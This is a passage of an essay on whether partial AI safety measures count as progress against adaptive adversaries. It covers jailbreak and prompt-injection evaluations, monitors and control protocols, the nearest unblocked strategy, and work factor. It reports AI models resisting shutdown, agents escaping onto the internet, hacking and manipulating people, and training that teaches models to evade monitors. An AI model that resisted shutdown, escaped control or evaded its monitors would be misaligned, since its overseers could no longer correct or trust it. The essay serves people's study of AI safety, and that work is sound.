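# Which Partial Safety Measures Count as Progress Against an Adversarial Worst Case

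## What changes when something searches for the gaps

In AI safety, a partial measure is a safeguard that its makers know fails in some cases. This describes nearly every safeguard on today's large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to write, answer questions and, increasingly, carry out tasks on a computer. Developers train a model to refuse requests for help with a weapon, but some wordings still get through. They also filter the model's answers, but the filter misses some harmful ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by over 100 experts, judged current techniques for managing AI risk to be "improving but insufficient".

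A gap in a safety measure may do little harm for years if people run into it only by accident. It matters far more in the adversarial worst case, where something capable searches for an input or action that defeats the measure. Researchers disagree about when to plan for that case and how much an incomplete measure helps in it.

### Faults by chance and faults by search

Suppose a bridge has a thousand bolts and one of them is weak. The strain from lorries and wind doesn't depend on which bolt is weak, the neighbouring bolts carry part of its load, and an engineer who knows roughly how many bolts are bad can work out how many extra the bridge needs. Now suppose a flawed lock opens to one of the thousand wrong keys on the market. Someone who tries a wrong key by mistake gets in one time in a thousand, which is good enough for a garden shed. A burglar with all thousand keys gets in after about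 five hundred tries on average, and can then use the working key on every visit and cut copies for friends.

One in a thousand parts is faulty in both the bridge and the lock. That share largely determines the bridge's risk, but it determines only how long the burglar needs to get past the lock.

Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, contrasted programming "Murphy's computer", where a program has to work despite random errors, with programming "Satan's computer", where it has to work while an intelligent adversary arranges for things to fail at the worst possible moment. Schneier took the second phrase from Anderson and Roger Needham. Schneier (2008), in *The Security Mindset*, described engineering as thinking about how to make things work and security as thinking about how to make them fail. Several readers objected that good engineers think about failure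 all the time. Another reader, Pat Cahalan, reasonably replied that engineers mostly study failures with no intelligence behind them, such as a flood that softens the soil under a building, while security people study failures that somebody causes on purpose.

In machine learning the same contrast goes by the names average case and worst case. Write $\ell(x)$ for the harm a system does on input $x$, and $D$ for the inputs it ordinarily meets. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, set two quantities side by side, which in simplified form are

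$$\text{average-case risk} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[\ell(x)], \qquad \text{worst-case risk} = \sup_{x}\, \ell(x).$$

A tester can estimate the mean harm over ordinary inputs from a few hundred random samples, but can't estimate the harm on the single worst input this way, because a random sample will almost never contain it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) gives the arithmetic for a system that fails once in a billion times. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding even one failure, so the testers would almost certainly conclude that the system never fails.

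Optimization pressure is the amount of search, by a person, a model or a training process, that favours whatever gets past a safety measure. People who misuse a model exert it when they reword refused requests and share the wording that works. A model pursuing aims of its own could also exert it by looking for actions its overseers will not notice. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) separate these two cases from mistakes. In their example of a mistake, an AI running a power grid overloads a line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance. Nobody is searching for the gap in that case, and they expect ordinary testing and staged release to greatly reduce the risk.

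Training can also push a model towards the gaps in a safety measure. It adjusts the model over many small steps towards whatever scores well. If a monitor's verdict is part of the score, the score rises when the model behaves better, but also when it keeps behaving badly in ways the monitor misses. Shah and colleagues are therefore wary of using a monitor as a training signal. This can happen without anyone intending to beat the monitor, and researchers dispute whether training counts as an adversary at all.

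### Kerckhoffs's principle and obscurity

Security engineers have an old rule for planning against a capable opponent. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, in *La cryptographie militaire*, listed six requirements for a cipher that an army could use in the field. The second is that the system must not require secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. This applied to the tables, code dictionaries and machines, but not to the key. His reason was that the French army used a code dictionary, and if the whole army were to write in cipher, many officers would need a copy, and a copy might be lost in any engagement. He wanted a method that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy.

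The third requirement is that correspondents can change the key at will. In *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, their preface to an English edition, Gantmann and Akhawe remark that people quote the second requirement and forget this one. The two belong together because an army can replace a lost key more easily than a whole system whose design is no longer secret. Engineers now use Kerckhoffs's principle to mean that a system should stay secure when the other side knows everything about it except a small, replaceable key.

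Kerckhoffs asked only for a cipher that was unbreakable in practice, and granted that a mathematically unbreakable one was impossible under the conditions he set. He still wanted more than the three or four hours of protection that some of his contemporaries thought was enough because orders in war soon go out of date. He pointed out that an enemy who has worked out the key once can immediately read every later message that uses it.

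Obscurity protects only while the other side does not know how the measure works. CERIAS's *Security Through Obscurity*, an essay from a security research centre at Purdue University, raises the objection that a password is a secret too. Two houses illustrate the difference. One has a keypad on the front door with a six-digit code, and everybody can see the keypad and knows how it works. The owner can calculate that a stranger with ten guesses has one chance in 100,000, and can change the code in a minute if it leaks. The other house has an unlocked door hidden behind ivy, and its owner has no way to calculate the chance that a visitor will notice it. The first visitor who does can come back at any time and tell others, and the owner cannot move the door.

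The computer scientist Ed Felten noted in a comment on the CERIAS essay that we can calculate the odds of guessing a random key but not the odds of guessing a design. Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning and set two conditions for a legitimate secret. The defender must be able to replace it easily, and an attacker who queries the system must not be able to extract it. A password that the login page revealed letter by letter would fail the second condition. Schneier (2002), in *Secrecy, Security, and Obscurity*, adds that a design whose exposure would break the system is part of the key. By that standard, airline security has dozens of keys, from the screening rules to the construction of the cockpit door, and exposing any one of them may be enough to break it.

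Hiding a design can still help. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, accept that an attacker who must first find out how a system works may have a harder time, but they consider it a mistake to rely on this. The CERIAS essay is more favourable to obscurity, arguing that an attacker who has to probe spends effort and may reveal the attempt.

### Five kinds of measure

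Refusal training changes the model itself and is meant to keep users from getting harmful help that the model has the knowledge to give. Developers reward the model for declining harmful requests, often using ratings from human reviewers. Many also write their own attacks and train the model to resist them.

Unlearning also changes the model, but it aims to remove a particular dangerous piece of knowledge or skill. If it succeeded, a user who got past the model's refusals still couldn't get that knowledge or skill from it. Shah and colleagues wrote in 2025 that successful unlearning had so far proved technically elusive.

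An output filter is a system, separate from the model, that checks the model's text before the user sees it and blocks what it classifies as harmful. It is meant to catch harmful answers that refusal training failed to prevent. A similar filter often checks the user's input.

Monitoring means watching a model's reasoning, internal activity or actions for signs of misbehaviour, usually while the model is in use and sometimes during training. It can reveal that a user is trying to misuse the model or that the model is pursuing its own aims. It prevents harm only if a person or program responds to the warning in time.

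A control protocol is a set of rules for using a model safely even if the model is trying to cause harm. It changes the model's surroundings by setting what the model can reach, which of its actions need a check, and who or what does the checking. Shah and colleagues compare the model to an untrusted insider in an organisation, and treat such rules as the second line of defence in case training has failed to produce a well-behaved model.

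### Fixed lists and adaptive attackers

Testers usually measure a safeguard by its attack success rate. They list things the system should not do, try to make it do them, and calculate the share of cases in which they succeed. Attacks on language models are mostly jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get the model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in material the model will read, such as an email, so that the model acts against its user.

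A success rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025) collected developers' figures on prompt injection for major models released between April 2024 and July 2025. The rates had been falling, but attackers with ten tries still succeeded about half the time. If every try had the same independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries would be $1-(1-p)^k$, and a 50% chance within ten tries would mean a little under 7% per try. Real attackers learn from their failures, so the formula is only a guide, but a developer could truthfully report either number for the same safeguard. Success rates also depend on the attacker's access. Some tests let the attacker inspect the model's inner workings, others reveal only the scores the model assigns to possible outputs, and the most restrictive show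 only the final text.

The most important factor is whether the attacks can change. A fixed test runs a list of known attacks, most of which worked against earlier models. It takes little effort to run and lets researchers compare defences. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the attack in response to the particular defence. They try something, see how the defended system reacts, keep what came closest to working and try again.

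*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences. For MetaSecAlign, a defence against prompt injection, the success rate rose from 2% with a fixed list of attacks to 96% with adaptive ones.

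A gap of that size has ordinary causes. Developers can see the public lists of attacks while they work, and some train their defences on similar examples. The listed attacks were developed against other systems, so their failure against a new one may show only that they do not suit it. The most important cause is that a deployed defence stays the same while the attacker studies it.

MELON, one of the 12 defences, relies on a hidden test prompt, and its results give a rough estimate of how much secrecy helps. Attackers who did not know the design succeeded 76% of the time, while those who knew it fully succeeded 95% of the time. Secrecy therefore lowered the success rate by 19 percentage points, but most attacks still succeeded.

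Uesato and colleagues had found the same pattern in image classifiers seven years earlier, and expressed it as a formula. Let $L$ be the true risk under the best possible attack within set limits, and $\hat{L}(f)$ the risk that a particular attack $f$ uncovers. They call the difference, $L - \hat{L}(f)$, the model's obscurity to that attack. One defence that had kept 75% accuracy in its original evaluation fell to 0% under a stronger attack, so it had seemed robust only because the original test was weak. They also warn that researchers who use $\hat{L}$ to guide the development of defences may produce models that lower $\hat{L}$ without lowering $L$.

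Later work has repeated the finding on a smaller scale. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports adaptive success rates of up to 50% against the defences that had done best on fixed lists of attacks. The experimenters used 40 cases they already knew to be vulnerable, because adaptive attacks on the full set would have cost too much, so the figure does not show how often such attacks typically succeed.

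A defence can survive a determined search for its gaps when its task is narrow enough. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine sets of defences against an automated attacker that tried to extract secrets from a model, revising its approach over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but a check on the model's answers, written in ordinary program code, let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. A few known secrets are presumably much easier to check for than harmful advice in general.

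Surviving a good adaptive test is evidence that a defence is strong, but not proof, because a better attacker may still break it. On a subset of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, their automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human attackers collectively succeeded every time. An overall rate is also an average over cases. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out that knowing a classifier withstands attack on 90% of its inputs gives no information about the inputs that are easiest to attack.

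A high attack success rate doesn't show how hard a defence was to break. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power and tested only whether each defence would break. They got past each of the four filters they tested in most attempts, but they still recommend filters as a useful, limited protection because filters stop some unskilled and opportunistic attackers. A measure can therefore fail against a determined search and still be worth having for some purposes, while another that looks just as good against a fixed list of attacks may add almost nothing.

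## The view that only a defence without gaps counts

Some researchers hold that a measure with a known gap adds almost no safety when the system searching for the gap may be far more capable than the people who built the measure. Although they don't claim that anyone can build a perfect system, they want trust to rest on one main defence with no gap that anybody can describe, and on a safety argument short enough to check. They accept other safeguards as backup for the main defence, but not as a replacement.

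### Ordinary paranoia and the security mindset

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set out this view in 2017 in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*. It is a dialogue between Coral, a computer security professional, and Amber, a philanthropist who wants a more reliable internet. Their main example is a computer that checks passwords. A programmer with what Coral calls ordinary paranoia imagines a thief reading the password file, and so hides it in a protected part of the disk. The programmer then imagines the thief getting in there too, encrypts the file, and hides the key somewhere else. This can go on until there are seven keys in seven places.

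Amber can tell that seven keys are hardly better than two, and Coral explains why. A thief who already has the encrypted file and the first key has probably found a way to read the disk directly, and can get the other keys the same way. Each hiding place also needs its own code, and the code that hides the fourth key may contain the flaw that lets the thief in.

Coral's solution is to store a hash of each password instead of the password itself. A hash is the output of a function that is easy to compute and impractical to reverse. When a user types a password, the computer hashes it and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who reads the file still doesn't have a password to type in. Every hiding place depended on the assumption that nobody could read the file, and hashing removes that assumption. Yudkowsky uses "security mindset" to mean the habit of looking for changes like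 this, which reduce the number of assumptions in the argument for safety.

This view is attractive because each uncertain assumption a system relies on makes it less likely to be safe. If a system is safe only when 20 independent assumptions all hold, and each has a 95% chance of holding, the system has about a 36% chance of being safe. With two such assumptions, the chance is about 90%.

Hashing has gaps as well. A user may choose "password" as a password, or a thief may read a password from the computer's memory just after the user types it. Coral accepts this and would still protect the file, in case the hash turns out to be breakable. She objects only to relying on several weak defences without a strong one. If someone who knows no cryptography applies twenty home-made codes one after another, thinking that they can't all be breakable, Coral expects an intern at the NSA, the American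 signals intelligence agency, to break them all in an afternoon.

An extra layer can even make a system weaker. Yudkowsky's *AI safety mindset*, a reference article from the same year, gives the example of the German Enigma cipher machine. In 1926 it gained a reflector, which sent each letter back through the machine's three wheels. This added more substitutions, but it also meant that no letter could be encrypted as itself, and codebreakers exploited this.

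The same article explains why security is harder than ordinary engineering by comparing two statements in logic. An engineer needs some design $d$ that works. A security engineer needs a design that no attack $a$ can break:

$$\exists d\; \text{works}(d) \qquad \text{versus} \qquad \exists d\; \forall a\; \neg\,\text{breaks}(a, d).$$

An engineer can show that a bridge stands by building it, but no number of failed attacks proves that a scheme will withstand every attack. Yudkowsky therefore wants designers to presume that every new scheme, including their own, is flawed.

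He considers security against a superintelligence unobtainable, although security professionals can, with enormous effort, stop a major government from reading someone's files over the internet and force it to send a burglar instead. He therefore thinks the main defence has to be an AI that isn't looking for a way to cause harm. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle*, an article from an online reference work on AI alignment, compares containment to the concrete shell around a nuclear reactor. Engineers build the shell in case the core melts down, but having the shell is no reason to let that happen. Similarly, developers may keep an AI off the internet, but they should first try to build one that would do no harm if it got online.

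Yudkowsky's dialogue gives a smaller example of the same approach. He had suggested a safeguard against an AI that improves itself overnight while nobody is watching, and someone replied that such fast improvement was unlikely. Yudkowsky answered that the design shouldn't depend on a guess about speed. The system should suspend itself after a set amount of improvement and wait for a programmer, whether the improvement took a month or a millisecond. He also prefers a list of methods the operator has approved to a list of forbidden ones, because the operator may not foresee every bad method.

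### The nearest unblocked strategy

Developers could instead forbid each bad behaviour as they notice it. The main argument against relying on this concerns an agent that searches for whichever plan scores highest. Let $U(\pi)$ be the score of a plan $\pi$, and suppose that the best-scoring plan is $X$, which the developers dislike. They define a forbidden set $B$ that contains $X$ and subtract a penalty $c$ from every plan in it:

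$$U'(\pi) = U(\pi) - c\cdot \mathbf{1}[\pi \in B].$$

If $c$ is large enough, the agent drops $X$ and takes the best plan outside $B$. Plans similar to $X$ usually score almost as well, since they share the features that gave $X$ its high score. The new plan, $X'$, is therefore likely to be similar to $X$ but just outside the developers' definition of $B$. If the features that raised the score also caused the harm, $X'$ does much the same harm. Alignment researchers call $X'$ the nearest unblocked strategy.

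The original example is an AI whose goal is to produce human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin. The programmers notice in time and add a penalty of 100 points for giving humans heroin, so the AI plans to use cocaine instead. They penalise every prohibited drug, and it plans to research a new one that isn't on the list. They manage to define a category for forcing any psychoactive drug on people, and the AI plans to build a separate machine to do it, then, after another patch, to pay humans to do it. When the programmers block those plans, it plans an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin voluntarily. They penalise that too, and the AI goes back to helping landladies take out the garbage.

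All seems well until the AI becomes capable enough to stop the programmers from editing it. It then finds that it could alter human brains to produce extreme quantities of their own opiates.

The story assumes favourable conditions for the programmers. They spot every plan before the AI carries it out, they can edit the AI until the last step, and each patch works as intended. But the AI behaves well after each patch only until it can think of more plans, and from the outside this temporary good behaviour looks the same as success.

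Something similar happened with Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat used to design fleets for a naval wargame around 1981. It found that damaged warships could trade places with undamaged ones held in the rear as fuel tenders. The organisers considered this too powerful and changed the rules for 1982. According to Lenat, the changes created more loopholes than they removed. One new trick was for a damaged ship to sink itself so it wouldn't slow the fleet.

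The argument depends on three conditions. The system must be searching for plans that meet some criterion, it must have too many options for anybody to list, and its designers must be unable to state fully what they want. Noughts and crosses fails the second condition. A programmer who forbids the centre square can check the other eight and confirm that none is almost the centre. Ordinary software may also have few enough flaws that patching eventually works. Schneier predicted in September 2026 that the number of software vulnerabilities found would keep rising as AI got better at finding them, and then fall as they ran out. If he is right, patching can succeed even against a very strong search, as long as the program doesn't keep gaining new flaws. An AI that acts in the world and keeps becoming more capable does not have a fixed set of bad plans.

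### Patch-resistant problems

The reference article *Patch resistant* defines a problem as patch-resistant if most simple solutions "will fail to resolve the difficulty and just regenerate it somewhere else". Such a problem can still be solvable, and someone who uses the term may well think that a solution exists but that nobody yet knows how to build it.

*Patch resistant* gives two usual causes. One is that the unwanted behaviour helps with almost any goal. An AI that has to fetch coffee can't do so while switched off, so avoiding shutdown helps it even if nobody gave it a wish to survive. Arbital describes several attempts to add a shutdown button. If developers reward the AI for having a button, it will still prefer that nobody presses the button. If they make it accept a press whenever the operators want one, it gains by influencing what the operators want. If they make it willing to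 shut down after a press, it may first build another agent to fetch the coffee.

One test result counts against the claim that simple patches fail, at least for current models. In a discussion of *Why corrigibility is hard and important*, from the online resources for a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, a critic quoted experimenters who had seen a model resist shutdown. When they told the model in one sentence that allowing shutdown mattered more than finishing the task, the resistance fell to zero. Defenders of the claim can answer that it concerns far more capable systems, but the critic also pointed to MIRI statements implying that such behaviour should already be appearing. The result gives much less information about a model that is searching for exceptions to the instruction.

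The other cause is that the behaviour people want is complicated, while the rule the AI follows is simple. People would rarely choose the plan that best satisfies such a rule, and changing the rule slightly will usually lead to a different bad plan.

*Patch resistant* compares this with a failure in early AI research. A burglar or an earthquake can set off an alarm. Someone who hears it suspects a burglar, but much less so after learning that there was an earthquake. Researchers who tried to write such reasoning as rules of logic needed more and more special cases. Causal models, which represent what causes what and how likely it is, later handled all of them compactly. Before that, adding fifty more special cases would have let a program pass fifty more tests without bringing researchers any closer to causal models.

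The article also warns that anything developers had to patch until it worked at one level of capability will probably break at a higher level. This is the most serious objection to patches, because developers will have tested them only on the weaker system.

### The prison offices

Ben Pace argued in *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* (2019) that watching an AI more closely can fail in the same way as patching it, even though better information seems like it should help with any problem. He imagined a prison whose staff send prisoners to work in its offices. Unsupervised, the prisoners may do poor work, make weapons or dig a tunnel. The staff begin to watch office block 17, where they reward good work and punish bad work and conspiracy. The work in block 17 improves, but the prisoners dig their tunnel in block 18.

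Pace concluded that more transparency can make a system more useful without making it more secure. People who can see part of what a model is doing can correct its mistakes there and get better work from it, but they can't rule out that it is working against them in a part they don't understand. Developers can already read every number inside a neural network, so in one sense it is completely transparent, but they can't yet say what most of those numbers mean.

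The example depends on there being a block 18. In a prison with only two blocks, watching one would halve the places to dig, and watching both would end the digging. Watching one block would also help if tunnelling through the other's concrete floor took ten years. Pace allows for this when he asks whether hostile activity can move to areas that are too hard or take too many resources to understand. Each measure therefore has to be tested for displacement. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that it would be better to avoid creating a powerful adversary.

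People who hold the strict view still count some incomplete work as progress. Pace gives the example of research into when training produces a system that does its own searching, and what such a system would search for. Yudkowsky wants researchers to build up a library of ideas whose consequences they understand, including ideas that fail. By this standard, learning exactly why a measure fails can be worth more than finding one that usually works for reasons nobody understands.

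### Small gains on a logistic curve

A measure with gaps might still slightly raise the chance of a good outcome. Yudkowsky questioned the value of such gains in a second dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*. In it, Amber has invested in a company building drones to trade goods in poor countries, and its director, Mr Topaz, takes no interest in how somebody might cheat the drones. She hopes that some advice could raise the chance of a secure product from 0% to 10%. Coral replies that effort multiplies the odds rather than adding percentage points. If the odds against success are 1,000,000 to 1, advice that makes success five times as likely improves them to 200,000 to 1, and the chance still rounds to 0.0%. A project that starts at 15% might rise to 30% or even 80%.

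If $p$ is the chance of success, the odds are $p/(1-p)$, and the log-odds $x$ are the natural logarithm of the odds. Turning this round gives the logistic curve:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Adding one unit to $x$ multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The gain in percentage points depends on where the project starts.

| Log-odds | Chance before | Chance after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
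| −6 to −5 | 0.25% | 0.67% | 0.4 |
| −3 to −2 | 4.7% | 12% | 7 |
| 0 to 1 | 50% | 73% | 23 |
| 3 to 4 | 95% | 98% | 3 |

The same improvement is worth about 55 times as much in the even project as in the near-hopeless one. If AI safety is close to the top row of the table and a partial measure adds one unit, it is reasonable to look for a different project.

The curve doesn't show which row AI safety is in, though, and people who disagree about that will disagree about nearly every partial measure. It is also a weaker reason to ignore small gains than it seems. Six steps of one unit each take a project from 0.25% to 50%. The first step adds 0.4 percentage points and the last adds 23, but the steps are the same size and could come in any order. A small first gain is therefore a good reason to stop only if nobody will take the other steps.

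Yudkowsky later used the curve in a way that gives partial work more credit. On April 1, 2022, he announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) calls the announcement "ostensibly an April Fool's Day joke". He proposed to measure dignity by how much an effort adds to humanity's log-odds of survival. On that scale, raising the chance of survival from 0.25% to 0.67% counts as much as raising it from 50% to 73%.

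The strict standard also makes sense only where failure would do great damage. A reader of the second dialogue who had worked in fraud prevention pointed out that banks tolerate some fraud, because it is a tiny fraction of their yearly costs, and don't take every precaution that security experts recommend. Coral similarly says that when software holds no valuable data and can't injure anyone, fixing bugs as they appear is probably the better use of money. The disagreement about AI is therefore partly about whether developers would survive a serious failure and be able to learn from it.

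### Learning the pattern behind the patches

Stuart Armstrong, who has written on the nearest unblocked strategy, suggested treating patches as examples. He imagined a cleaning robot that rushes through its work and knocks over a white vase. Its owners forbid it to break white vases, and next time it breaks a blue one. They forbid that too, then red vases, then mauve-turquoise ones. A person would have understood after the first complaint that the owners didn't want any vases broken. Armstrong asked whether a robot could also work out what all the patches have in common and avoid breaking vases in general. He hoped that a broad enough set of patches might let an AI infer unwritten restrictions, such as a rule against imprisoning small children.

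One argument for his idea is that neural networks often generalise well to new cases. A rule that protects every vase is simpler than one that protects only vases of listed colours, so a system that learns the simplest rule should learn the right one. Another participant replied that the simplest rule may be the wrong one. If people reward an AI by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" is simpler than any account of what they value, and fits the evidence just as well. Armstrong also worried that the AI might learn to manipulate the human.

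Recent results favour Armstrong more than the vase story suggests. *Automated alignment researchers* (2026), a paper published by Anthropic in August, describes AI agents that search for ways to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks. The best methods significantly reduced their target failure. They also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used in their search, in open-ended audits over several turns of conversation, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. A patch that only moved the failure just outside the training examples would probably have done worse on these tests. But none of the tests involved a model that was looking for exceptions and was far more capable than its testers, which is the case Yudkowsky's argument is about.

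Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, raised a different objection in a discussion with Yudkowsky. He read the argument as a case against one type of design. He agreed that a system told to maximise something, with a list of forbidden methods attached, "looks totally doomed", but he expected sensible people to build something else for that reason. Yudkowsky expected other designs to end up searching for a maximum too. Today's language models don't work from a hand-written score for happiness, so the heroin story doesn't describe them directly. Training still favours whatever scores well, but whether it produces systems that search for plans in the way the argument requires depends on how models develop.

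### Christiano's worst-case research method

Christiano keeps the worst case as the standard but still counts incomplete work. In *My research methodology* (2021), he calls an AI egregiously misaligned if it strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. He wants a training method for which nobody can tell a plausible story that ends in such an AI. The method must also be competitive, meaning developers wouldn't give up much by using it. He proposes a method, looks for a story in which it fails, and repairs or replaces it. One plausible story is enough to reject a method, even if the events in it are unlikely.

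He begins with an AI that predicts what cameras will show after each possible plan, and people who rate the predicted videos. In the failure story, the AI understands the world better than the raters do. It finds a plan that quietly gains control of the cameras and makes them show a pleasant fiction, which the raters prefer to any real future.

The repair is to give the raters AI assistants that point out consequences they have missed. That fails if the AI has learned facts that no camera shows, such as what code a computer is running, through a search too large to break into pieces for the assistants. Christiano's next proposal is to search only for models of the world that a person can understand with help. He then imagines an AI that represents the world purely as atoms, with no link to anything people care about. This story is impossible, because the computer would have to simulate itself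 in full detail. But a less extreme story, in which the AI thinks in concepts that are alien to people, is still possible, so this proposal needs repair too.

None of the three methods passes, and a developer who used one of them would have a system with a known gap. Christiano still learns from each failure what difficulty the next method has to handle and which part of the failed method to keep. If a failure story proves impossible, he can rule out the danger it described. If every method fails for the same reason, he can try to explain why alignment is impossible in the worst case, which he counts as a second kind of success. *How to do theoretical research*, a guide to this way of working, describes the same pattern in mathematics, where tools built for one major problem also solve related problems until someone finds a new question they can't quite answer.

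Christiano therefore considers a safety method inadequate if there is one plausible story of how it fails, but he counts research that finds such a story as progress. Under his approach, a new filter that stops 90% of attacks would count as little progress unless researchers learned from its failures how to build a better one.

Christiano's standard is slightly looser than Yudkowsky's. He gave himself a 25–50% chance of finding a method that survives every failure story he can think of. At best, he expected to have convincing arguments and years of failed attempts to break the method, with no proof of safety. He also thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that theory would yield no big insights and that only experiments would matter. A commenter ranked five standards of evidence, from a story about how a scheme works to a written argument with concrete and very probable premises. Christiano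 placed himself around the middle and treated the written argument as a later stage of the same work.

Yudkowsky objected in the comments to Christiano's description of egregious misalignment as an extreme and somewhat strange failure. He considered it the default result of strong optimization, and said that nobody could yet show concretely how to avoid it. Christiano changed the wording, but added that they disagreed about the odds mostly because of his own belief that "winging it" was much more likely to work for long enough, until early AI systems had completely changed the situation. So he plans his research for the worst case, though he thinks a less complete solution may well be enough.

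### The view in 2025 and 2026

MIRI's researchers have not relaxed their standard. In *The Problem*, Bensinger and colleagues (2025) wrote that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". They think a sufficiently aggressive government policy response could avert catastrophe. This follows from Yudkowsky's 2017 position that the way to win against a superhuman adversary is never to face one. If no technical defence is good enough, the remaining option is to stop people from building the adversary.

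In September 2026, a year after the book appeared, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, by Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, listed events that they saw as bearing on the book's argument. AI agents at OpenAI had got out onto the internet in the spring and hacked other companies in July. In a similar incident involving Anthropic, agents had manipulated people. These incidents make it harder to dismiss the idea of a model that searches for a way past its restrictions. They are weaker evidence that partial measures are useless, because when containment fails visibly, developers get a warning while the system is still weak enough to stop.

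People who hold the strict view would not change their minds much because current models behave well, since they expect failure at a higher level of capability. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, shares part of that concern. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he called most current language models "pretty well aligned" but said he was still very worried about future ones.

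## The view that raising the attacker's cost is progress

Safe makers rate a safe by how long it will hold out against someone with certain tools, perhaps half an hour against a drill and a power saw. If a guard reaches the shop ten minutes after the alarm goes off, half an hour is enough, and a safe that held out for a week would be no better. Many security engineers judge computer defences the same way. They count a measure as progress if it makes an attack cost more than the likely attackers can pay, or more than success is worth to them, even though a richer attacker would still get through.

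### Work factor

In their 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder borrowed a principle from physical security: compare the cost of getting round a mechanism with the resources of a potential attacker. This cost, called the work factor, is the time, money or skill that an attacker who knows the design needs to succeed. Bellevue University's *Is it time of Security Rating of Software and Systems?* connects the principle with the ratings on safes.

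Their example is a four-letter password, which has $26^4 = 456{,}976$ possibilities. Someone who types each guess at a terminal, at five seconds a guess, needs 26 days of nonstop typing to try them all. A spy whose computer tries a million passwords a second needs less than half a second. Whether the password is strong or weak therefore depends on who is trying to guess it.

The attacker's hopes matter as well as their budget. Write $C$ for the cost of an attack, $B$ for the most the attacker can spend, $p$ for the chance of success and $V$ for what success is worth to them. A rational attacker goes ahead only if

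$$C \le B \quad\text{and}\quad C < pV.$$

Even a fraudster who can afford it won't spend \$2,000 to rob an account that holds \$500. But someone who wants to kill a great many people doesn't measure the gain in money, so a cost they can afford does little to deter them. Only their budget and skill limit them.

As a model becomes more capable, $p$ and $V$ both rise, because its help is more likely to work and can do more damage. A safeguard that was once adequate can therefore become inadequate without getting any weaker. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, asks developers to specify how their safeguards will strengthen as a model gives more help with biological weapons. It also asks them to report how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how the model performs once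 they have. It sketches "safeguard levels", which would let a developer claim that a safeguard is adequate against one sort of attacker but not another.

Saltzer and Schroeder warned that the work factor principle applies only imperfectly to computers. Somebody who tests a safe knows roughly how fast a drill cuts steel. But many computer protections can't be broken by systematic search, so the attacker has to wait for a hardware fault or find a programmer's mistake. That might take ten minutes or ten years, and it is very hard to estimate reliably. The effort needed for a jailbreak is hard to estimate for the same reason, since it mostly goes into finding a wording that works. If a tester finds one in 40 hours, the work factor is at most 40 hours, and somebody with a better idea may need only one hour.

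### Costs paid once and costs that grow

A defender can make an attack impractical with little effort, for example by lengthening a password. The table gives the time needed to try every password made of random letters.

| Letters | At a million guesses a second | At a trillion guesses a second |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 seconds | 0.5 microseconds |
| 8 | 2.4 days | 0.2 seconds |
| 12 | 3,000 years | 27 hours |
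| 16 | 1.4 billion years | 1,400 years |

The second computer is a million times faster than the first, but adding five letters more than cancels that advantage. The defender's work grows in proportion to the number of letters $n$, while the attacker's grows as $26^n$. Cryptographic keys work the same way, since each extra binary digit doubles the number of keys to try.

Suppose an attacker rents \$5,000 worth of computing for a day and finds a wording that gets past a model's refusals. If the wording is a universal jailbreak, meaning it works for most harmful requests in a domain, the attacker never has to pay again. If a thousand people use it, it costs \$5 per person. The price of the search may also fall. If computing halves in price every two years, an attack that costs \$1 million today will cost about \$31,000 in ten years, even if nobody finds a better method.

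A measure that makes jailbreaks harder to find is still some progress, even if an attacker only has to find one once. It stops people who lack the resources or give up easily, provided that nobody who finds a jailbreak shares it. It helps more if the developer notices the jailbreak and blocks it within days, because the attacker then has to find another. It only briefly delays a government or a model that can run the search itself.

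Making an attacker's work grow like $26^n$ is progress against far stronger attackers, including ones the defender hasn't imagined, but only if they have to use that route and there is no shortcut. A long password doesn't help somebody who tells it to a stranger over the phone. Nobody has proved that RSA, a cipher widely used on the internet, is unbreakable, and a fast way to factor large numbers would defeat it.

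No known safeguard on language models multiplies an attacker's work the way adding characters to a password does. A developer can train a model on twice as many refusals, but this isn't known to even double the attacker's work. For now, attackers can get past most of these safeguards with work they only have to do once.

### Obscurity as an extra layer

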